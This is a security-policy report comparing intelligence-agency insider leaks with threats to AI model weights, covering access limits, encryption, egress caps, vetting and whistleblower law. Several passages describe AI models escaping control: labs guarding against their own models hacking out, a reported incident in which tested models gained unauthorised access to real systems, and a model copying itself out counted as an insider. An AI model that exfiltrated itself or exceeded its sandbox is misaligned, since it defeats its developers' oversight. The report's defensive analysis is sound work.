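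Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so engineers have to permit each connection rather than notice and close the bad ones. The company required internal services to verify one another's identity, retired old configurations, and recorded more of what happens on each machine.

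Of these changes, the cut in standing access is the closest to RAND's advice on people. It also makes the second-approver rule more useful, because people with standing access make fewer requests that need approval. Anthropic did not say how many accounts had standing access before or after, so the cut could have been small or large.

Anthropic published one staff count. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. The figure shows how much effort the company was willing to divert, but not how many people could reach the weights, and some of the 150 worked on reliability or privacy rather than security.

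Anthropic wrote that it also had to guard against its own models hacking their way out of its systems, and against attackers using its models or other models to break in. The blogger at ai.rud.is (2026) found that offensive hacking had driven more of the changes in the August edition of the risk report than any other subject, including changes to the appendix on weight security, although the report had no chapter on hacking.

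At the same time, Anthropic has been letting more outsiders work closely with its models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company had embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models. Independent testers need to see what employees see to check the company's claims. They mostly use the models, and testing how a model behaves does not in itself require a copy of the weights, but "employee-like access" could include more than use. Anthropic could clarify this by stating which of the four kinds of access the evaluators have.

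#### The delay and the securities filing

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented this and other voluntary steps as a start on rules he wanted Congress to adopt, including risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development.

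*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a short passage by Amodei on security. His company delayed the start of pretraining from November to January, by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of both than it then had, and that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial, given that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

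Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to projects that included alignment. By delaying pretraining, the company admitted, at an unusually large sacrifice, that its weights were not yet protected well enough for the next model. Outsiders can see what it gave up, but not how much safer the weights will be in January. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how it would divide the time between security and alignment.

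Anthropic had already told investors something similar in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The filing has a long chapter on risks and, according to Zhou's summary, describes weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. EconoTimes reported that the prospectus also disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new base model, to strengthen safeguards against the theft of weights. That is probably the same delay, although the prospectus account mentions only security.

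Companies list every danger they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning about espionage does not show that an attack was likely. The warning is still notable when compared with the February risk report, because the attackers Anthropic warned investors about included the ones it had placed outside the scope of its protections eight months earlier.

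According to the filing, US export rules may also require a permit before people of certain nationalities can see some of Anthropic's technology or source code, even inside the United States. Anthropic acknowledged that its compliance measures had not always worked and that it had voluntarily reported violations to the authorities. Such rules are a crude substitute for need to know, because they restrict access by nationality rather than by whether someone's job requires the weights.

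### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI said in June 2024 that access to stored weights required approval from more than one person, that private connections kept the storage off the open internet, and that its research systems could reach only a set list of outside destinations. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had since tightened controls, with fingerprint checks at some doors, isolated computers for its most valuable technology, and fewer staff admitted to each sensitive project.

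These measures serve the same purposes as Anthropic's. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties them to what a model can do. If a model reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards, including security controls, in place before deploying it. At "Critical" capability, the safeguards must also be in place during development. The framework does not show how many of OpenAI's people or partners are subject to each control.

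Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale. The 2025 versions recommended security roughly at RAND's Level 2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and Level 3 or 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. The levels are higher for research models because a thief might use one to help build better models. Since RAND placed insiders at Level 3, the framework recommended protection against them only for models that could accelerate research. These recommendations were minimums, and Google may well do more.

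Google also designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so much of its operations staff belongs to the same corporate group as its researchers. It therefore has to trust fewer organisations, but the number of people it must trust is still not small. Its product that runs in customers' own buildings also adds outside administrators.

An outsider can use the three companies' documents to compare their policies, and all three restrict access and outgoing traffic. But the documents omit how many people and accounts can reach the weights and how many copies exist, so an outsider can't judge which company's weights are more exposed.

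### Weights that got out

The known leaks of model weights came through people outside the company who had received a copy. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files kept circulating, and nobody has publicly identified the person who leaked them. In June, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta questioning how it had released the model. Meta released the model's successor, Llama 2, for general download in July.

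A similar leak happened to the French company Mistral in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, which can help a company trace a leak. Mensch reacted mildly and suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

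The Meta and Mistral leaks both involved full, working weights, and neither company could get them back. The recipients already had the files, and only the terms of access prohibited sharing them, so no one had to break into either company. Both companies also published weights for other models, so they had accepted more exposure than a company that keeps every model closed. The cases are good evidence about the risk of handing out copies, but much weaker evidence about the risk from technicians at a site the developer controls.

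### Employees who took code and designs

Prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files described the chips, software and networks of the data centres where Google trains and runs its models. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The charges concerned designs and code for this infrastructure, not the theft of a model's weights.

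In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, whom it accused of copying confidential files about its Grok models before he was due to join OpenAI. A judge temporarily restricted his work on AI and ordered him to hand over material. xAI publicly accused him mainly of taking trade secrets and technical files, and did not announce that Grok's weights were missing. xAI also sued OpenAI, but the judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 and allowed xAI to file a new version. The accusations against Li come from a former employer competing fiercely for staff, so they should be treated with more caution than Ding's conviction.

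Controls built around weights would not necessarily protect what Ding took. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that methods and design knowledge are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that someone can pass on some of them in a short conversation. The report identifies 44 kinds of attack on this knowledge and proposes a separate set of five security levels for it. Weights are easier to isolate because they are a specific set of very large files.

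### Contractors and partners who had only use

Several cases from 2025 and 2026 involved people who could use a model in ways that ordinary customers could not. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes contractors who used Anthropic's models in their work for the company from May 2025 to April 2026, without the filters that normally block requests about biological weapons. They received no weights, but a person with unfiltered use can ask for the help that makes a dangerous model worth protecting. A company should therefore count these people too, on a separate list from those who can reach the weights.

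Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's environment. Anthropic had limited the model to selected organisations. The company said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access reached its own systems. Anthropic could cut such users off, which would have been impossible if they had the weights.

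Partners' mistakes also contributed to three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. Outside testers were running its models without the usual safeguards against hacking, in an environment that was supposed to be closed but was connected to the internet. The models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Nobody took weights, and Anthropic said its internal security had played no part because the fault lay in a third party's configuration. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them on the condition that testers check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor its network activity while it runs.

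## Where the comparison between secret documents and model weights holds and fails

The Manning, Snowden and Teixeira cases exposed five weaknesses: open search, administrator privileges, unsupervised support staff, warnings that supervisors didn't pass on, and no count of how many people had access. An AI company can check for each of these at its inference sites, the data centres where copies of a trained model process users' requests.

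### The five weaknesses at an inference site

Open search of intelligence databases has the weakest counterpart in the handling of model weights. Agencies opened their databases to one another because an analyst can't request a record without knowing that it exists. Staff at an inference site already know which model each server should load. A company can therefore close its weight files to almost everyone without bringing back the failures that led to the reforms after 2001. It would still repeat the mistake in Manning's case if it kept weights on shared storage that any employee's account could open. That is more likely on research computers, where people compare many models and share files.

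Administrator privileges pose almost the same risk to model weights as to secret documents. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read whatever is in memory, including decrypted weights. An engineer could also have the kind of cover Snowden had. Installing a new model at several sites involves moving terabytes, so the volume of data alone would not reveal a theft. The destination would be a better clue, because a company can list every machine that should receive the weights and block transfers to any others, whereas NSA documents had legitimate readers in many places.

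Data centres also operate overnight, as Teixeira's building did. A technician can't print a model, but might remove a storage drive or attach a device to a running server. An encrypted drive is useless without the key, but the running server holds decrypted weights.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires at least two people with the company's highest level of vetting to be present in such rooms at all times, and everyone else to have a constant escort. But the standard describes a closed network with no outside connections, on which a company trains models and uses them internally. Ordinary inference sites serve the public over the internet, so they can't meet the standard and its rules don't cover them.

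Warnings go unreported because of how people behave, and nothing about model weights makes that easier to fix. The problem may be worse at an inference site, where a technician may work for a cloud provider or a contractor while another company owns the weights. Teixeira's supervisors feared that security officials would overreact, and a contractor's manager may also fear losing the customer. Unless the contract requires reporting to the owner of the weights, the contractor could keep a warning to itself, much as Teixeira's squadron did with the memoranda about him.

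As with secret documents, access to model weights can go uncounted, because software accounts and AI agents can reach the weights as well as people can. But a company can keep a better count than the NSA did with its spreadsheet. It can require every server to prove what hardware and software it is running before giving it a key to decrypt the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this proof, called remote attestation, as one of the two main properties of protected hardware, along with isolation. The log of released keys then also serves as a list of working copies, though it would miss any copy someone made before the company encrypted the model.

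### Staff who never need to read the weights

An intelligence report is useless until somebody reads it, so agencies had to give analysts readable copies, and the workstations that Teixeira maintained had to display intelligence to the people around him. At an inference site, only the chips need access to the model weights. An AI company can therefore deny its whole operations staff access to the weights without slowing down inference, which no intelligence agency could do with its analysts and their reports.

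Confidential computing, which decrypts weights only inside protected hardware, is the main way to do this. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a complete system has to encrypt users' requests before they enter, protect the weights in the chips' memory, isolate the calculation from the rest of the server, and keep the answers encrypted until they reach the user.

Parts of this are already on the market. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside a protected virtual machine. Microsoft publishes a policy stating which versions of the model and its software may run there, and outsiders can verify that policy. Apple's Private Cloud Compute limits insiders differently, by frequently wiping and rebuilding its computing environments. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence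 (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the next rebuild would undo an insider's tampering.

The hardware still has gaps. According to the *SL5 Standard*, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on protections in the server's main processor rather than on the AI chip. Chip makers also don't promise to stop physical attacks, a serious omission at a site where many technicians work. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that no single one would release. Chip makers need years to add the missing protections. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* judges that current best practice at frontier AI companies falls short of RAND's highest security level.

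Even perfect isolation would leave some people with power over the weights, because somebody has to manage the keys and approve the software that runs inside the protected hardware. An engineer who can approve a harmful program could do damage without opening the weight files. Isolation reduces the number of people the company has to trust, and most of those who remain may work at headquarters.

### How size helps and what one copy costs

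Teixeira did damage with a few photographed pages. A similarly small part of a model's weights would be almost useless, because each answer depends on weights throughout the model. A thief would need to copy nearly all of them, and at ten megabits per second, copying the hypothetical two-terabyte model described earlier would take more than 18 days.

Under the *SL5 Standard*, hardware at the edge of the network caps outgoing data at a rate so low that copying the model out would take too long even if nobody noticed. This works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the network.

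A busy inference site makes that condition hard to meet. Suppose it sends 50 million replies a day at four kilobytes each. That is 200 gigabytes a day, which adds up to the size of the whole model every ten days. If the company set its cap 10% above normal traffic, a thief could copy out the model in 100 days using the spare 20 gigabytes a day. Monitors would have a good chance of noticing a theft that slow, but the cap alone would no longer rule it out.

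A model's size offers much less protection against someone in the building. A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and fills in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second. Harold Martin allegedly took 50 terabytes of data from the agencies where he worked. A thief could also compress the model first. The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 was a compressed version and still worked.

A successful theft is also worse with weights, because the thief gets the whole model and the company has nothing left to protect. Manning took more than 700,000 documents but left most US secrets untouched, and faster action against Teixeira would have protected everything he had not yet posted. Nevo and colleagues warned that someone who stole weights would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". After a leak of documents, an agency can move troops or change codes, but a company can't change a stolen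 copy of its model. It can release a better model, which makes the copy less commercially valuable over time but no less dangerous. Detection is therefore less useful for weights than for documents unless it comes before the copying ends.

### Motives and criminal law

Manning and Snowden said they acted in the public interest, while Teixeira shared secrets with online acquaintances. Model weights are a file of numbers from which the public could learn almost nothing about a company's conduct, so an employee who wanted to expose wrongdoing would do better to take test results or internal messages. Someone who steals weights is more likely to want money or to work for a state.

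Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from US intelligence to guard against spies. The chief executive of Strider, a security firm, told reporters that states target large technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Spies tend to be more patient than people who leak to the public, and they have no reason to publish what they take. The companies may therefore never learn of a theft through publication, which is how most of the recent leakers were exposed.

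Money and espionage don't explain every leak. Meta's and Mistral's models spread freely online, and nobody is known to have profited. The *SL5 Standard* also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out as an insider, which has no parallel in the intelligence cases. Limits on outgoing data help against that risk, unlike background checks and prison sentences.

Different laws apply to classified documents and model weights. Prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, which covers national defence information. A commercial model is not normally classified, so prosecutors would probably rely on the trade secrets and economic espionage laws they used against the Google engineer Linwei Ding. Those laws also carry long sentences, but they protect a secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it, so a company that left weights on laptops could weaken the case against a thief.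 Economic espionage also requires proof that the accused intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit.

A recent case at OpenAI illustrates the difficulty. On 9 October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer there. The Justice Department said he had hidden a recorder in an executive conference room (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, reposted by CFW, 2026). Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and son (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). But the charge was intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and the FBI accepted that he might not have been acting for the Saudi authorities (Kommersant, *WSJ*, 2026). No court had tried the allegations.

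### Research secrets are more like documents

If the allegations are true, Alfozan hid a recorder in an OpenAI meeting room to capture conversations rather than model weights. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers say AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Such controls would help protect files, but Alfozan already had no authority to attend meetings in that room. OpenAI's staff found the recorder about two days after he allegedly installed it, and a list of authorised readers would not have helped them find it.

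Research methods can be very valuable. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. RAND cites this estimate in its report on research secrets. Experts at RAND's workshop said that some of the most important ideas in the field could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, which limits on outgoing data would not prevent.

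Stolen weights and stolen methods also help different thieves. A small criminal group would gain more from the weights, because anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model at once. A rival developer might prefer the method, which requires data and engineers as well as chips but can be used to build one model after another.

Researchers, like intelligence analysts, have to read the secrets they work with, and they often need to combine ideas from several projects. Role-based access and compartments would reduce what one person could take, but they would also hinder this work. Strict compartments could make a company miss discoveries, much as poor sharing made agencies miss warnings before 2001. AI companies therefore face the same trade-off that Lieberman and Collins argued over when they protect research secrets, but mostly not when they protect weights at an inference site, because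 the staff there have no use for the contents.

### Twenty hypothetical sites

Suppose a company serves one model from 20 sites (all numbers in this example are invented). Each site has 30 operations staff, including guards, electricians, hardware technicians and system administrators. Three people at each site install and update the model. Ten engineers at headquarters manage the keys and approve the software that runs on the servers.

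The company could run the sites in three ways:

- **Open administrator rights.** Every member of the operations staff has an administrator account, so that whoever is on shift can fix any fault.
- **Role-based access.** Only the three installers at each site can open the weights.
- **Two-person control with encrypted weights.** The servers decrypt the weights only inside protected hardware, and nobody can release a key or export a copy without a second person's approval.

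RAND recommends both encrypting model weights and limiting access to them by role. The table shows how many people could copy the weights without anyone's help.

| Arrangement | Site staff | Headquarters engineers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open administrator rights | 20 × 30 = 600 | 10 | 610 |
| Role-based access | 20 × 3 = 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Two-person control, at the sites only | 0 | 10 | 10 |
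| Two-person control, at headquarters too | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, role-based access reduces the number of people who can copy the weights more than closing sites does. If the company shut 15 of its 20 sites but kept open administrator rights, 150 site staff could still copy the weights, compared with 60 under role-based access at all 20. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights at a small number of sites, mainly so that other parties can monitor all use of a model. Having fewer sites may be worthwhile for monitoring, but a company that needs many sites can still use role-based access to reduce the number of people it has to trust.

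If the number of sites grew to 40, the site figures in the first two rows would double to 1,200 and 120, and those in the other rows would stay at zero.

The zeros understate the risk, because two people can conspire. If two installers at the same site must approve a copy, there are three possible pairs per site and 60 pairs in all. If any two of the 60 installers could approve one, there would be 1,770 pairs. The larger number is not necessarily worse, since colleagues who share a shift may be more likely to conspire, or to approve each other's requests without looking.

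One insider can also deceive another, as Snowden did when he captured a colleague's password. Suppose an installer who tried this would succeed one time in a hundred. If everyone is equally likely to try, the 60 installers would pose about as much risk as 0.6 of a person who could act alone, which is a thousandth of the risk from 600 such people. Flaws in the hardware or the approval software could easily matter more than the remaining risk from installers.

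### Whether AI staff should have clearances

Access limits reduce the number of people a company must trust, and vetting is meant to make the remaining ones more trustworthy. Nevo included personnel security in his proposal for a national push towards RAND's highest security level. The *SL5 Standard*, by Lisa Thiergart and her co-authors, is more detailed. It proposes five levels of vetting, from basic checks for ordinary employees to interviews and intensive monitoring for the custodians of weights. Employees at every level would fill in a form modelled on the government's questionnaire. The company would screen them again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

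Thiergart and her co-authors call this the closest a private company can get to government clearances, and they doubt it is enough against a determined state. They suggest companies may need the government's help. An agency can check intelligence files that no employer can see, which might expose a planted agent with a clean public record. RAND's report on research secrets recommends cleared staff, or an equivalent check, only at its highest level, and calls this an imperfect defence.

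State law makes private vetting harder. A California law gives job candidates the right to request a copy of certain background reports. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which campaigns against economic espionage, told the Senate that this can prevent companies from checking candidates for foreign influence, because candidates should not see their own counterintelligence assessments.

A 2026 memorandum from President Trump's administration told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The partnerships could include help with vetting staff, but the memorandum does not require staff to hold clearances.

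The intelligence record gives only modest support for stricter vetting. Manning, Snowden, Teixeira and the CIA programmer who took the Vault 7 tools all had clearances, which shows that a clearance is a poor substitute for limits on access. Their cases cannot prove that vetting is worthless, because they do not show how many dangerous applicants it kept out.

#### Foreign-born researchers

Requiring clearances would make hiring harder in a field that recruits worldwide. Some clearances are open only to citizens, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) points out, and the process is too slow to bring in outside experts during a crisis. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Some of them are US citizens, so a citizenship rule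 would exclude a smaller share.

Restricting access by nationality can be very disruptive. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that cybersecurity executives asked the administration to reverse the order, arguing that it could help US adversaries more than it hurt them. The department lifted the order on 30 June. Because the order covered use of the models rather than possession of the weights, it affected far more people than a rule about weights would have.

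Just Security favours vetting proportionate to what each person can access. Most employees would have only a basic check. Those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would answer questions about foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights would face the strictest scrutiny. Nationality alone would not decide the result, although export rules would still bar Chinese nationals from some weapons-related work.

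Narrowing access by role before vetting suits inference sites better than blanket clearances. In the hypothetical company, role-based access leaves 70 people to vet closely instead of 610, and few of them would be researchers. A company that has not narrowed access first would have to either investigate hundreds of people or trust them without checks.

#### Outside scrutiny

Clearances also bring secrecy rules that affect people outside the company. An academic or evaluator who needs a clearance to examine a model may need permission to publish what they find. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that treating AI as a security emergency moves decisions to a smaller group and weakens the usual expectations of debate, disclosure and oversight.

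Some of this secrecy already exists without clearances for company staff. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details of the government's new process with AI companies remain confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how a company protects its weights would help a thief. But outsiders need enough information to judge whether the protections work. The NSA's audits became useful to the public only because the inspector general published redacted versions.

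#### Whistleblowers

Clearances could make it riskier to report a problem. An agency can end a cleared person's career by withdrawing the clearance, and US courts generally refuse to review the merits of those decisions. Just Security suggests that agencies could keep sensitive findings to themselves and give the company only a recommendation about access. That would protect intelligence sources, but an employee who had complained about safety might not be able to tell whether the recommendation was honest or a reprisal.

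Legal protection for AI employees who report problems is patchy. Federal trade-secret law protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It offers little protection to an employee who thinks a lawful practice is dangerous. In 2025 California passed a law that protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. It mainly covers those whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so a night technician at a cloud provider would probably not qualify.

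A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. It would let workers report a security flaw or safety failure to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. If the company retaliated, they could win back their jobs and receive twice their lost pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

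Twenty-two groups have backed the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. The office argues that restrictive nondisclosure and severance agreements, which AI companies have allegedly used, discourage employees from speaking to the government. Companies legitimately need such agreements to protect research secrets, but they can exempt reports to Congress or law enforcement.

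Protecting whistleblowers can also help protect the weights. The bill covers "AI security vulnerabilities", so it could protect a worker who reported unlocked server racks after a manager ignored the problem. RAND puts whistleblower protection at the second of its five levels for research secrets, among measures that most companies could adopt quickly. It calls for staff with security clearances only at the fifth.
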